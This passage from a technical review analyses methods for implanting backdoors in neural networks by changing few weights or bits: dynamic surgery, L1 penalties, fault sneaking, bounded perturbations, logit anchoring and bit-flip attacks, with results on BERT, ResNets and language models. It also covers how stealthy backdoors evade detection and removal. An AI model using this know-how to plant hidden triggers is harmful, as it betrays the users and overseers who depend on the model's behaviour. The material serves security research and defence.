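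The last method draws a straight line from the original weights to the reference weights and divides it into a few steps. For each weight, it multiplies the gradient at each step by the distance the weight moves in that step, then adds up the products. A weight that moves by 0.10 where the average slope is −0.2 is credited with lowering the loss by 0.02. A weight that moves by 0.02 where the slope is −5 is credited with lowering it by 0.10. Selection by loss reduction would therefore prefer the second weight, even though the first changes more and would be preferred under selection by change.

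The third family, dynamic surgery, starts by letting every weight change, then shrinks the set of weights that can change as training continues. Unlike the compression step of Liu and colleagues, it lets the remaining weights adjust after each cut, so pruning weakens the attack less when weights have overlapping effects.

### The dynamic loop, step by step

The version that worked best ranks weights by how far they have moved. It keeps a set S of weights that may still change and a running score for each.

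1. Put every weight in S and set every score to zero.
2. Take one training step on a batch that contains poisoned examples, updating only the weights in S.
3. For each weight in S, multiply its old score by α, a number slightly below 1, and add the square of its current distance from its original value.
4. At regular intervals, after a short initial period, remove the lowest-scoring weights from S and reset them to their original values. Never take S below the target n.
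5. Return to step 2. Once S has n weights, stop removing them and keep training those that remain.

The running score keeps a weight from being removed because of a single unlucky step. With α = 0.95, a measurement counts for about 60% as much ten steps later. A variant called gradient-based dynamic surgery adds the squared gradient, instead of the squared distance, to the score. Resets are permanent in both versions, so a weight that would have become useful late in training cannot be restored once it is reset.

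The parameter η controls how gradually weights are pruned, but the paper defines it inconsistently. In the algorithm, η is the share of S that each round deletes, while in an appendix formula it is the share that each round keeps. The BERT experiments used η = 0.95, with a round every 30 steps. If each round deleted 95%, S shrank from 110 million weights to 1,000 in four rounds, finishing around step 210 of 40,000. If each round kept 95%, this took 227 rounds and finished around step 6,900. The second reading fits the appendix's advice on timing much better, but the paper has no conclusive evidence for either.

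Under either reading, the weights to keep were chosen early, and most of the training run went into adjusting their values. This is clearest in the image experiments, where η was 0.9 and pruning rounds came every ten steps. Even the slower schedule would have cut 11 million weights to 100 by about step 1,200, before the end of the first pass through the training set, and another 199 passes followed.

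### Two text classifiers

Zhang and colleagues tested these methods on two BERT film-review classifiers, one using IMDB, a collection of full reviews, and the other using SST-2, a collection of single sentences. The trigger was the rare word "cf" inserted at a random position, and the attacker wanted the model to classify negative text containing it as positive. Each group of three figures in the table gives clean accuracy (%), attack success rate (%) and consistency.

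| Method | Weights free to change | IMDB | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | none | 93.59 / – / – | 92.03 / – / – |
| Ordinary training | 110 million | 93.26 / 100.0 / 0.697 | 90.14 / 100.0 / 0.511 |
| Random choice | 100 million | 93.33 / 100.0 / 0.723 | 91.97 / 100.0 / 0.565 |
| Random choice | 10 million | 93.66 / 100.0 / 0.885 | 92.66 / 100.0 / 0.711 |
| Random choice | 1 million | 93.51 / 100.0 / 0.910 | 91.97 / 100.0 / 0.818 |
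| Random choice | 100,000 | 65.68 / 55.84 / 0.143 | 84.40 / 68.24 / 0.434 |
| Chosen by loss reduction | 1,000 | 93.23 / 100.0 / 0.835 | 90.94 / 99.10 / 0.824 |
| Dynamic, by change | 1,000 | 93.49 / 100.0 / 0.941 | 92.09 / 99.55 / 0.920 |

The dynamic method restored all but about one in 110,000 weights to their original values. On SST-2, consistency rose from 0.511 to 0.920, while attack success fell by less than half a point. If each consistency score compares right and wrong answers, then ordinary training changed whether the model was right on about 80 sentences per thousand, and the dynamic method did so on about 12. On IMDB, the figures are 37 and 7 per thousand. The SST-2 test set had only 873 sentences, so the improvement there is about 60 sentences.

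Much of this improvement did not require choosing the weights carefully. Changing a random million weights, less than 1% of the model, produced a backdoor that worked perfectly on both tasks and raised consistency to 0.910 and 0.818. Changing a random 100,000 failed badly. Careful selection mattered below that point, where it let the attacker change a hundred times fewer weights.

The failed attacks also lowered clean accuracy, by nearly 28 points on IMDB. A likely explanation is that the poisoned examples acted as mislabelled data. If the available weights can't make the network respond to the trigger "cf", a negative review containing it is effectively an ordinary negative review labelled "positive". Training on many of these pushes the network towards classifying negative reviews as positive, whether or not they contain the trigger.

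The table also shows that the number of changed weights doesn't determine the side effects by itself. On IMDB, changing a million randomly chosen weights gave a consistency of 0.910. Changing 1,000 weights chosen by loss reduction gave only 0.835, while the dynamic method reached 0.941 with the same number.

### An image classifier, down to one weight

The CIFAR-10 experiments reduced the perturbation to even fewer weights. Zhang and colleagues took a ResNet-18 with 11 million weights and a clean accuracy of 93.87%, and used a five-pixel pattern near the bottom right corner as the trigger for "airplane". The last column of this table estimates how many test images per thousand went from correctly to incorrectly classified or the reverse. It is calculated from the accuracy and consistency figures and does not appear in their paper.

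| Method | Weights changed | Clean accuracy (%) | Attack success (%) | Consistency | Changed per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 11 million | 92.72 | 98.56 | 0.572 | 54 |
| Random choice | 10,000 | 91.01 | 95.96 | 0.641 | 52 |
| By gradient | 10,000 | 93.85 | 98.20 | 0.711 | 33 |
| By change | 10,000 | 93.97 | 98.57 | 0.754 | 28 |
| By loss reduction | 10,000 | 94.17 | 98.47 | 0.784 | 24 |
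| By loss reduction | 1,000 | 93.75 | 98.07 | 0.807 | 22 |
| By loss reduction | 100 | 92.85 | 96.36 | 0.733 | 33 |
| Dynamic, by gradient | 500 | 93.91 | 97.75 | 0.818 | 21 |
| Dynamic, by change | 500 | 94.01 | 98.25 | 0.819 | 21 |
| Dynamic, by change | 100 | 93.65 | 97.97 | 0.829 | 20 |
| Dynamic, by change | 10 | 92.76 | 96.87 | 0.736 | 33 |
| Dynamic, by change | 3 | 91.47 | 95.51 | 0.683 | 45 |
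| Dynamic, by change | 2 | 86.38 | 86.02 | 0.489 | 100 |
| Dynamic, by change | 1 | 92.88 | 10.50 | 0.761 | 30 |

Changing fewer weights improves consistency only down to around 100 to 500 weights, below which it falls. The consistency scores of 0.829 and 0.819 are too close to locate the peak more exactly. Changing three weights still produces a working backdoor, but it alters more than twice as many answers as changing 100. Changing two causes more collateral damage than ordinary training on all 11 million weights.

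The one-weight attack failed, which is the only reason it looks less harmful. A tenth of CIFAR-10 images show airplanes, so a success rate of 10.50% means the trigger had almost no effect. Training still moved the weight far enough to change about 30 answers per thousand, more than the working 100-weight backdoor changed. One weight is too few for this method and this fixed trigger, but a different search might still find one that works.

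An attacker who doesn't mind side effects could change just three weights, but one who wants the backdoored model to answer like the original should change a few hundred. Zhang and colleagues put the minimum for CIFAR-10 at about 500. They require that clean accuracy not differ significantly from the original model's, and that attack success not differ significantly from that of ordinary training. The 100-weight attack failed the second requirement, with a success rate of 97.97% against 98.56% for ordinary training. Each test compared only three runs, so it could easily have missed a small difference.

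The rise and fall suggests two opposing effects. Training an unneeded weight lets it drift, which disturbs other answers. If too many weights are removed, each remaining one probably has to change more. This second effect is a guess because Zhang and colleagues did not publish the sizes of the surviving entries, although the first-order arithmetic supports it.

The drift might have little to do with the backdoor. Ordinary training on CIFAR-10 ran for 200 passes through the data, which may be enough by itself to change many individual answers. Training all the weights on clean data for just as long would show how much of the inconsistency comes from training alone, but the paper doesn't include this control.

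ResNet's normalisation layers keep running averages of the signals that pass through them, and these averages affect the output although they aren't trained weights. Zhang and colleagues froze the averages in the surgery methods, which makes the comparison with ordinary training harder to interpret. If ordinary training let the averages drift, some of the gap between 0.572 and 0.819 comes from them and not from the number of changed weights. This doesn't affect the comparison among surgery methods, which all froze the averages, or the BERT results, because BERT's normalisation layers keep no running averages.

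The method of selecting weights mattered more as the number of weights fell. With 100 weights, consistency was 0.733 with selection by loss reduction and 0.829 with the dynamic method. Selection by loss reduction scores weights using a reference model in which all 11 million changed together, so a weight that contributed a lot there may be a poor choice when only 99 others change. The dynamic method removes weights while the rest adapt, so its later choices reflect how the smaller group behaves. The choice of score seems to matter less, since ranking by gradient and ranking by change gave almost identical results with 500 weights.

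### Why the L1 penalty did worse

On all three tasks, the penalty produced either a weak backdoor, a change that was not sparse, or both.

| Task | λ | Weights changed | Clean accuracy (%) | Attack success (%) | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 0.3 | 45.1 million | 93.50 | 99.17 | 0.882 |
| IMDB | 0.4 | 22.2 million | 91.82 | 11.22 | 0.758 |
| SST-2 | 0.4 | 22 million | 92.09 | 92.34 | 0.984 |
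| SST-2 | 0.6 | 7.7 million | 91.97 | 75.45 | 0.961 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 303 | 92.06 | 93.24 | 0.712 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.2 | 488 | 92.28 | 94.60 | 0.715 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 19 | 58.05 | 57.60 | 0.222 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 1 | 75.14 | 27.35 | 0.358 |

A known drawback of the penalty is that it also shrinks the entries it keeps. Suppose two weights act independently, each with curvature 1, and the backdoor works best when they change by 0.50 and 0.10. With λ = 0.2, the smaller entry goes to zero, as the attacker wanted, but the larger one shrinks to 0.30. At that point, a larger change would still lower the attacker's loss, but the penalty exactly cancels the benefit. Perturbation pruning would also remove the smaller entry, but it would leave the larger one at 0.50.

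Shrinkage would explain the odd SST-2 result, in which 22 million weights changed but consistency reached 0.984, the highest in any of the experiments. That score implies only about two changed answers per thousand sentences. The dynamic method changed 22,000 times fewer weights but had about five times as many side effects, so many very small changes can disturb a model less than a few large ones. However, the backdoor with 22 million changed weights failed on nearly 8% of triggered sentences, compared with less than 0.5% for the dynamic method, so part of its consistency came from the attack not fully working.

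Shrinkage doesn't explain the CIFAR-10 result as well. Shrinking the entries of a perturbation should make the attack weaker and less harmful to clean accuracy, yet the penalty cut clean accuracy to 58% with 19 changed weights. The dynamic method kept it at 92.76% with only ten. The penalty may have selected a bad set of weights, or training may have become unstable. Zhang and colleagues did not retrain the same 19 weights without the penalty, which would show whether the problem was the choice of weights or the values assigned to them.

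BERT was trained with the AdamW optimiser, which divides each gradient by a running estimate of its typical size before taking a step. The threshold γ therefore acts on the rescaled step, so a weight with a tiny but consistent gradient can pass, while one with a steep but erratic gradient may not. This could be why tens of millions of BERT weights still changed under the penalty, even at settings strong enough to spoil the backdoor.

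With the penalty, an attacker who wants exactly 100 changes also has to find a suitable λ by trial and error, while the dynamic method lets them set that number directly. On CIFAR-10, doubling λ from 0.1 to 0.2 increased the number of changed weights from 303 to 488.

### The "grandmother cell" explanation

Zhang and colleagues use the idea of a grandmother cell, from neuroscience, to explain why changing so few weights is enough. A grandmother cell is a hypothetical neuron that responds only to one complex, meaningful stimulus, such as the sight of one's grandmother. If a network has units that respond mainly to the trigger, an attacker can change the weights connected to them without changing the network's other behaviour.

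As evidence, they report that more than half of the 1,000 weights the dynamic method selected in BERT belonged to the embedding of "cf". An embedding is the list of numbers that a language model looks up for a particular word, and in this version of BERT each list has 768 numbers. This explains why the side effects were small, because a review without "cf" never uses those numbers, so changing them can't affect its classification.

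But it is weak evidence for grandmother cells. BERT has a separate embedding for every word in its vocabulary by design, so this selectivity comes from a lookup table rather than a specialised neuron. The changed weights also can't all have been in the embedding of "cf", because consistency on text without that word would then have been exactly 1. It was 0.941 on IMDB and 0.920 on SST-2, so nearly all of the remaining side effects must come from the other changed weights, which the model also uses on ordinary reviews.

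An image classifier has no such table, so CIFAR-10 is a better test. When the dynamic method changed only three weights, they always connected to the same channel in the output of the third convolutional layer. A channel is a grid of values that records where a learned feature appears in an image. Zhang and colleagues fed the model a blank image, then the same image with the trigger, and measured the largest change in each of the layer's 128 channels. Most channels did not change at all, but the one connected to the changed weights usually did, and its change ranked among the ten largest.

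This shows that the pruning found a channel sensitive to the trigger, which an attack would need in any case. A grandmother cell would also have to respond to almost nothing else, and a blank image can't test that. Comparing the channel's response to the trigger with its response to thousands of ordinary photographs would have been more informative. The paper also doesn't specify whether the measurement used the original model or the backdoored one, where the attack itself might have made the channel respond.

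The side effects are evidence against a strict version of the hypothesis. Changing three weights tied to one channel changed whether the model was right on about 45 answers per thousand, so ordinary images must have depended on that channel too. If the model had a dedicated trigger detector, changing three weights attached to it should have disturbed the model less than changing 100 weights did, but it disturbed the model more. A safer conclusion is that some weights matter much more to the trigger than to other inputs, and that this imbalance is extreme for a rare word and modest for a patch of pixels.

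### Dialogue systems and larger models

Some changes do not shrink to a few hundred weights. Zhang and colleagues also tried two harmless edits on dialogue systems with 22 million weights each. One taught a system trained on film dialogue to stop producing offensive words. The other taught a system trained on everyday conversation to answer "May the force be with you" with "And also with you". Both worked, but they changed about 5 million weights, nearly a quarter of the model.

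Offensive replies fell from 2.2% to zero whether the researchers changed all the weights or only 5 million. For the greeting, the F-score, which combines missed greetings and false alarms, was 98.09% with all the weights changed and 98.94% with 5 million. Consistency rose from 0.312 to 0.390 on the offensive-reply task and from 0.157 to 0.330 on the greeting task. These gains are much smaller than those for the classifiers, and the models' other replies still changed a lot.

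Zhang and colleagues interpret the minimum number of changed weights as a rough measure of how complex the new behaviour is. On that view, avoiding offensive language is naturally more complex than spotting a five-pixel patch. It is less obvious why a fixed reply to a fixed phrase should need 10,000 times as many changed weights as the CIFAR-10 backdoor. The dialogue systems had a different architecture and had to produce whole sentences. The researchers also edited them with a separate, smaller set of conversations because they assumed the original training data was unavailable. Any of these differences could have raised the count.

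The classifier experiments gave the attacker easier conditions. The attack used the full original training set, so every batch could include ordinary examples with correct labels, and the triggers were a single rare word and a fixed patch. A trigger that used common words or depended on meaning would not give the attack an embedding that ordinary text rarely uses. The researchers also tried many values of n and λ but described no separate set of examples for choosing among them. On SST-2, they tested on the sentences normally reserved for such choices, so the best figures may be slightly optimistic.

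The largest model in these experiments had 110 million weights, and there appears to be no replication from 2025 or 2026 that prunes a backdoor in the same way on a model with billions. The fewest changed weights that met Zhang and colleagues' standard were about 500 of 11 million for the image classifier and 1,000 of 110 million for BERT. A model ten times larger needed only twice as many changes, which might suggest that the number grows slowly with size. But the two models also differed in task, architecture and trigger, and 1,000 was the lowest number tried on BERT.

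## Experiments that limit the number, size or side effects of changes from the start

The pruning experiments changed many weights and then restored most of them. An attacker can instead build a limit into the optimisation problem before training starts. Researchers have limited four quantities in this way: the number of changed weights, the size of the largest change, the drift in the model's outputs on clean data, and the number of stored bits that differ from the original. The targeted attacks among these also use a loss that rewards ordinary behaviour, so the limit is rarely the only protection for the model's other answers.

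### Limiting the number of changed weights

In the fault sneaking attack, the attacker holds R images with known labels, wants to change the labels of S of them, and wants the other R − S to keep theirs. Zhao and colleagues minimise

D(δ) + G(θ + δ),

where D is either the L0 count or the L2 size of the perturbation, and G adds up one penalty per image. The penalty is

c · max(Z_other − Z_t, 0),

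where Z_t is the network's score for the label the attacker wants, Z_other is the highest score for any other label, and c sets the importance of the image. The penalty vanishes once the wanted label has the highest score. For the R − S images that should stay the same, the wanted label is the correct one.

Because the L0 count has no useful gradient, Zhao and colleagues use the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), a standard technique that splits a hard problem into easier ones. It keeps two versions of the perturbation, z and δ, along with a running total s of the disagreement between them. Each round has three steps:

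1. Choose z to make D small while staying close to δ − s.
2. Adjust δ to reduce the image penalties while staying close to z + s.
3. Add z − δ to s, so that a lasting disagreement pulls harder in the next round.

A constant ρ sets the size of the penalty for disagreement. In the first step of the L0 version, keeping an entry of size a adds 1 to the count of nonzero entries, while setting it to zero adds a penalty of ρa²/2, so the step keeps the entry only if a² is greater than 2/ρ. With ρ = 200, entries smaller than 0.1 become zero and the rest keep their full value, which avoids the shrinkage that an L1 penalty causes. The L2 version changes only this step, shrinking every entry by the same factor, which makes the perturbation smaller but not sparse.

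Zhao and colleagues compared the two versions on the last layer of their MNIST network, which has 2,010 weights and biases.

| Images to relabel, out of images held | L0 version: number changed | L0 version: L2 size | L2 version: number changed | L2 version: L2 size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 1,026 | 863 | 1,431 | 393 |
| 5 of 10 | 1,208 | 804 | 1,432 | 344 |
| 5 of 20 | 1,606 | 498 | 1,964 | 226 |

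Changing fewer weights required a longer perturbation, as the first-order arithmetic would suggest. In the first row, a 28% lower count came with 2.2 times the L2 size. The sizes look odd, though, because a length of 863 spread over 1,026 weights is about 27 per weight, and trained weights are usually well below 1. The paper doesn't discuss this, but if the published figures are squared lengths, the typical change would be about 0.9 and the L0 version's perturbation would be about 1.5 times as long as the other.

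The number of changed weights rises with the number of images the attacker wants to relabel. The next table shows how many weights change when every image in the attacker's set is a target (S = R), so none has to keep its label.

| Layer the attacker may change | Weights and biases in it | 1 image | 4 images | 16 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fully connected | 205,000 | 14,016 | 40,649 | 120,597 |
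| Second fully connected | 40,200 | 5,390 | 14,086 | 34,069 |
| Last | 2,010 | 222 | 682 | 1,755 |

Increasing the number of images sixteenfold required six to nine times as many weight changes. Attacks on the last layer needed the fewest changes, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to that layer's more direct influence on the output.

These counts are well above the true minimum. The bias-only version of the attack relabelled one image with two changes, and the search that ended up with 222 changes could have used the same two. The table is therefore better evidence of how the count grows than of how many changes an attacker needs.

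The side effects depended heavily on R. This table gives accuracy on the full test set, which was originally 99.5% for MNIST and 79.5% for CIFAR-10.

| Images held (R) | MNIST: S = 1 | S = 4 | S = 16 | CIFAR-10: S = 1 | S = 4 | S = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 85.2% | 64.7% | 29.7% | 57.7% | 44.9% | 18.3% |
| 200 | 96.7% | 95.4% | 92.6% | 72.3% | 69.6% | 35.4% |
| 1,000 | 98.7% | 98.1% | 96.9% | 78.5% | 77.5% | 76.4% |

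An attacker with 50 images ruined the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy by changing the labels it gave to 16 of them. With 1,000 images, the same attack reduced accuracy by about three percentage points. Both attacks used the same L0 objective, so minimising the number of changed weights did little to preserve the network's ordinary behaviour unless the attacker also had enough examples of it. On MNIST, having more images also reduced the number of changed weights when the attack relabelled four or fewer images. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model that must preserve more answers has to stay closer to the original.

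When the attacker targeted fewer than ten images, nearly every attempt succeeded. With more targets, about ten succeeded however many the attacker tried, and Zhao and colleagues interpret this limit as the network's tolerance for hidden faults. But the last layer of the MNIST network has 200 inputs, so in principle it can fit arbitrary labels to roughly 200 images if their inputs to that layer are linearly independent. At least when R is small, the limit may therefore come from the optimiser rather than the network.

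### Limiting the size of every change

Garg and colleagues put no limit on the count. Their attacker can change every weight, but none by more than ε. The loss for a triggered input is the cross-entropy between the altered model's prediction and the attacker's label, where cross-entropy is a standard penalty for giving the right label a low probability. For an ordinary input, the loss is λ times the cross-entropy between the altered model's prediction and the original model's. In symbols, Garg and colleagues minimise

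Σ CE(M′(x + T), y_T) + λ Σ CE(M′(x), M(x)), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

If a training step pushes a weight outside its permitted range, the method moves it back to the nearest edge of that range. With ε = 0.01, a weight that started at 0.30 must stay between 0.29 and 0.31. The training set contains one triggered copy of every ordinary example. In the main experiments, λ is 1.

The table shows two of their CIFAR-10 networks. Relative length is the perturbation's L2 norm as a percentage of the original weights' L2 norm.

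| Limit ε | ResNet-20: clean accuracy (%) | Attack success (%) | Relative length (%) | ResNet-56: clean accuracy (%) | Attack success (%) | Relative length (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 91.48 | – | – | 93.27 | – | – |
| 0.002 | 86.82 | 18.11 | 1.76 | 89.34 | 75.39 | 2.90 |
| 0.005 | 87.27 | 90.62 | 4.20 | 91.95 | 99.92 | 5.65 |
| 0.01 | 89.76 | 99.78 | 6.88 | 92.23 | 99.99 | 9.49 |
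| 0.02 | 90.03 | 99.95 | 8.69 | 92.52 | 99.98 | 11.78 |
| None | 90.21 | 99.98 | 9.14 | 92.89 | 99.99 | 13.02 |

Garg and colleagues gave ResNet-56 a backdoor that worked 99.92% of the time while changing each weight by at most 0.005. But limiting the changes did not protect accuracy on clean inputs, which rose each time they loosened the limit and was highest with no limit. Under the tightest limit, ResNet-20's backdoor worked only 18% of the time, and the network lost nearly five points of clean accuracy.

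The text classifiers showed a similar dip. One film-review model started at 79.96% accuracy. At ε = 0.005, it fell to 72.76% with a half-working backdoor, and at ε = 0.1 it recovered to 78.87% with a perfect one. Garg and colleagues suggest that under a tight limit the optimiser uses the small change it is allowed to install the backdoor, while a looser limit lets it preserve accuracy as well. Raising λ improves ordinary accuracy but weakens the backdoor.

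A small L∞ size may still help a change hide among rounding errors, but as a way of preserving behaviour it looks counterproductive.

The limit may also do less than it seems, because a backdoor trained into a finished model tends to stay close to it anyway. In *How to Inject Backdoors with Better Consistency*, Zhang and colleagues measured this on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-34. Backdoor training that started from the clean model ended at an L2 distance of 2.1 from it, while backdoor training that started from random weights ended 44.1 away. Their explanation uses the second-order approximation. Let η be the number of poisoned examples per clean example, g* the gradient of the loss on the poisoned examples, and H the Hessian of the loss on the clean ones. For a small perturbation,

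δ ≈ −ηH⁻¹g*.

If A is g*ᵀH⁻¹g*, the loss on poisoned examples falls by about ηA, while the loss on clean examples rises by about ½η²A. With one poisoned example for every ten clean ones (η = 0.1), the rise is a twentieth of the fall. The perturbation is short when g* is large and points in a direction where the clean loss is nearly flat. A rare word or a mark in a usually blank corner meets that condition, because the clean data hardly constrain the weights that respond to it.

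### Limiting the drift in the model's outputs

The second term in Garg and colleagues' loss already pulls the altered model towards the original's predictions. Logit anchoring, the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, makes this pull the main constraint. A logit is the raw score a classifier gives a class before it converts the scores into probabilities. If dᵢ is the change in the logit for class i on a clean input x,

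dᵢ = sᵢ(θ + δ, x) − sᵢ(θ, x),

then the anchoring loss is the sum of dᵢ² over all the classes. Training minimises

[L(clean and poisoned data) + λ · L_anchor(clean data)] / (1 + λ).

This method does not limit how many weights change or by how much. The anchoring term does not require correct labels, because the original model supplies the targets.

Zhang and colleagues justify the loss through the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. If pᵢ and pᵢ* are the original and altered probabilities, it equals Σpᵢ log(pᵢ/pᵢ*), which is zero when they match. For small changes in the logits,

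KL ≈ ½[Σpᵢdᵢ² − (Σpᵢdᵢ)²].

The bracket is the variance of the drift across classes, weighted by the original probabilities. It can't exceed Σdᵢ², so the divergence is at most about half the anchoring loss, or about a quarter using a standard bound on the variance. A small anchoring loss therefore guarantees that the probabilities barely move. Anchoring is stricter than it needs to be to keep the probabilities stable, because adding 3 to every logit leaves them unchanged but gives a large anchoring loss.

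They compared anchoring with four alternatives on a ResNet-34, giving the attacker only 640 CIFAR-10 images. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) is the variant mentioned earlier that penalises changes to weights important for the original task. The last column again shows changed answers per thousand, estimated from the published accuracies and correlations.

| Method | Attack success (%) | Clean accuracy (%) | Average squared logit distance | KL divergence | Correlation | L2 size | Changed per 1,000 |
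|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 94.72 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Plain tuning | 97.63 | 93.58 | 1.387 | 0.071 | 0.697 | 1.510 | 34 |
| L2 penalty | 93.48 | 93.68 | 1.158 | 0.063 | 0.729 | 0.879 | 30 |
| EWC | 95.20 | 93.81 | 1.420 | 0.059 | 0.739 | 1.420 | 29 |
| Sparse surgery | 97.67 | 93.89 | 1.207 | 0.055 | 0.752 | 1.449 | 27 |
| Logit anchoring | 97.28 | 94.41 | 0.356 | 0.014 | 0.859 | 1.331 | 15 |

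Anchoring more than halved the number of changed answers and lowered attack success by about a third of a percentage point. The L2 penalty reduced the perturbation's size by over 40% but barely improved consistency, and its backdoor failed more often.

With the full training set, the size of a perturbation did not predict its side effects. Anchoring produced a longer perturbation than plain tuning (2.233 against 2.109) but raised the correlation from 0.739 to 0.822. The L2 penalty roughly halved the length to 1.096 but left the correlation almost unchanged at 0.742.

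The advantage of anchoring varied by dataset. On CIFAR-100, it raised the correlation from 0.775 to 0.916, but attack success fell from 96.30% to 94.10%. On Tiny-ImageNet, every method reduced clean accuracy by more than ten points, and anchoring only improved the correlation from 0.705 to 0.741. On IMDB, with 64 sentences available to the attacker, anchoring and sparse surgery had correlations of 0.470 and 0.465. Surgery had the lower KL divergence there, 0.534 against 0.702, even though anchoring provably bounds KL divergence. That bound covers the clean examples used in training, and 64 of them may be too few for the effect to carry over to new reviews.

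Zhang and colleagues also tested whether anchored backdoors were easier to find or remove. A test for unusual confidence on images with random noise easily detected a backdoored model trained from scratch but missed the models tuned from the clean model. Further training on 2,000 samples removed the backdoor from the model trained from scratch, partly removed it from the plainly tuned model, and failed to remove it from the anchored one. A stronger defence that used another clean model as a teacher removed nearly all of the backdoor in every case.

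### Why a few stored bits can change a lot

An attacker who corrupts a model in memory changes bits, and a weight's bits have very different values. Many deployed networks store each weight as a whole number multiplied by a fixed step Δ. In a common eight-bit format, the bits v₁ to v₈ stand for

(−128v₈ + 64v₇ + 32v₆ + 16v₅ + 8v₄ + 4v₃ + 2v₂ + v₁) · Δ.

Flipping v₁ moves the weight by one step, while flipping v₈ moves it by 128 steps, about half the range, so a weight stored as 5 becomes −123. In floating-point formats, flipping the sign bit turns θ into −θ, and flipping an exponent bit multiplies or divides the weight by a power of two. In the usual 32-bit format, that factor is 2¹²⁸ when the highest exponent bit of an ordinary weight is flipped.

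Each bit flip changes one weight, so a limit of k flips keeps the number of changed weights (the L0 count) to at most k, but it barely restricts the L2 or L∞ size of the change. Garg and colleagues instead limit the size of the changes, which barely restricts how many weights can change.

### Crude damage from flipped bits

The simplest use of this is to wreck the model. *Bit-Flip Attack* (2019), by Rakin and colleagues, introduced a progressive search for the most harmful bits. The objective, as *Attacking Graph Neural Networks with Bit Flips* (2023) restates it, is to choose altered weights Ŵ that maximise

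L(Φ(X; Ŵ), t) − L(Φ(X; W), t),

the rise in the network Φ's ordinary loss on a batch of inputs X with labels t. In each round, the search uses gradients to pick candidate bits within each layer and records the loss that results from flipping them. It then compares layers and keeps the most damaging choice. Recomputing the gradient each round matters for the same reason as in the multi-step attacks described earlier.

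Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, report that this search needed 11 flips to remove about 99.7% of a ResNet-50's accuracy. Their own method, which flips only sign bits and needs no data, removed 99.8% with two. The quadratic approximation gives a sense of why sign bits matter. Reversing a weight's sign changes it by −2θᵢ, so with the other weights fixed the loss rises by

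½Hᵢᵢ(2θᵢ)² = 2Hᵢᵢθᵢ²,

four times the cost of deleting the weight. Most sign bits are still harmless. In many of the image classifiers that Galil and colleagues tested, flipping up to 100,000 random ones did not consistently reduce accuracy.

They also tested three language models on 50 mathematics problems.

| Model | Original accuracy | Chosen sign flips | Accuracy after | Random sign flips | Accuracy after |
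|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 78% | 2 | 0% | 27 | 70% |
| Qwen3-4B | 86% | 4 | 4% | 100 | 80% |
| Nemotron Nano 8B | 94% | 17 | 0% | 100 | 92% |

Fifty problems are enough to detect a collapse in accuracy, but too few to measure a small change. Flipping a single chosen exponent bit reduced accuracy to 0% in all three models, and even flipping one random exponent bit reduced Qwen3-30B-A3B's accuracy to 6%.

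Galil and colleagues call such attacks stealthy because a handful of flips is hard to trace, but the change in behaviour is easy to notice. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, responded to mathematics problems by repeating a stock sentence. The low number of flips shows how fragile the models are, but it isn't evidence that an attacker could give a language model one hidden behaviour with two flips and leave the rest intact. The damage is also easier to defend against because it is concentrated in a few bits. Galil and colleagues found that protecting a small fraction of the most vulnerable sign bits made models substantially more resistant.

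### Targeted changes with a cap on flipped bits

Bai, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Versatile Weight Attack via Flipping Limited Bits*, tried to change chosen answers and keep the others. Let b be the original bits that the attacker may alter, V their number, and b̂ the altered version. The attack minimises

λ₁L₁(b̂) + λ₂L₂(b̂), subject to b̂ ∈ {0, 1}ⱽ and d_H(b, b̂) ≤ k.

L₁ is low when the attack succeeds, and L₂ is the ordinary loss on a small set of correctly labelled images. The Hamming distance d_H is the number of bits that differ. k is a firm cap, unlike the L0 term in fault sneaking, which the optimiser can trade against success.

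Gradient methods can't search directly over patterns of zeros and ones, so Bai and colleagues replace the binary condition with two continuous ones. Every entry of b̂ must lie between 0 and 1, and b̂ must be at distance √V/2 from the point whose entries are all ½. Only the corners of the cube, where every entry is 0 or 1, satisfy both. They then use ADMM to handle the two conditions alternately, much as in fault sneaking.

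Their first version makes a network assign a single image to a class the attacker chooses, changing only the last-layer weights for that class and the image's correct class. They tested it on networks with 8-bit weights, using 1,000 images per network, and compared it with adapted versions of earlier attacks.

| Method | CIFAR-10, ResNet-20: clean accuracy (%) | Success (%) | Bits flipped | ImageNet, ResNet-18: clean accuracy (%) | Success (%) | Bits flipped |
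|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92.16 | – | – | 69.50 | – | – |
| Retraining the last layer, no cap | 85.01 | 100.0 | 1,508 | 59.33 | 100.0 | 277,424 |
| Fault sneaking | 88.38 | 98.9 | 186 | 69.27 | 99.7 | 441 |
| Gradient descent attack | 86.73 | 99.8 | 27 | 69.26 | 100.0 | 19 |
| Capped bits | 88.20 | 100.0 | 5.6 | 69.41 | 100.0 | 7.4 |

(Retraining flipped 392 bits when the CIFAR-10 network stored its weights in four bits instead of eight.)

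The capped attack needed the fewest bit flips in both cases, but on CIFAR-10 fault sneaking left clean accuracy marginally higher, even though it flipped 33 times as many bits. Both attacks lowered clean accuracy there by about four points to relabel one photograph, a drop that a routine accuracy test could catch.

Accuracy on ImageNet fell by only 0.09 points, probably in part because ImageNet has a thousand classes. The two classes whose weights changed account for a fifth of the test images in CIFAR-10 but only 0.2% in ImageNet, so even severe harm to those classes would hardly affect overall ImageNet accuracy.

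In the second version, the attacker creates a backdoor by choosing the bits and designing the trigger together. On the ImageNet ResNet-18, an average of 3.4 flips gave 95.63% success and lowered clean accuracy by 0.05 points. An earlier method, targeted bit Trojan, flipped 605 bits for similar success and lowered clean accuracy by 3.5 points. But much of the low count is due to the size of the trigger, as a separate test on CIFAR-10 images (32 by 32 pixels) shows.

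| Trigger size (pixels) | Clean accuracy (%) | Attack success (%) | Bits flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6 | 51.84 | 95.02 | 14.9 |
| 8 × 8 | 75.40 | 95.18 | 9.6 |
| 10 × 10 | 88.82 | 95.67 | 4.3 |
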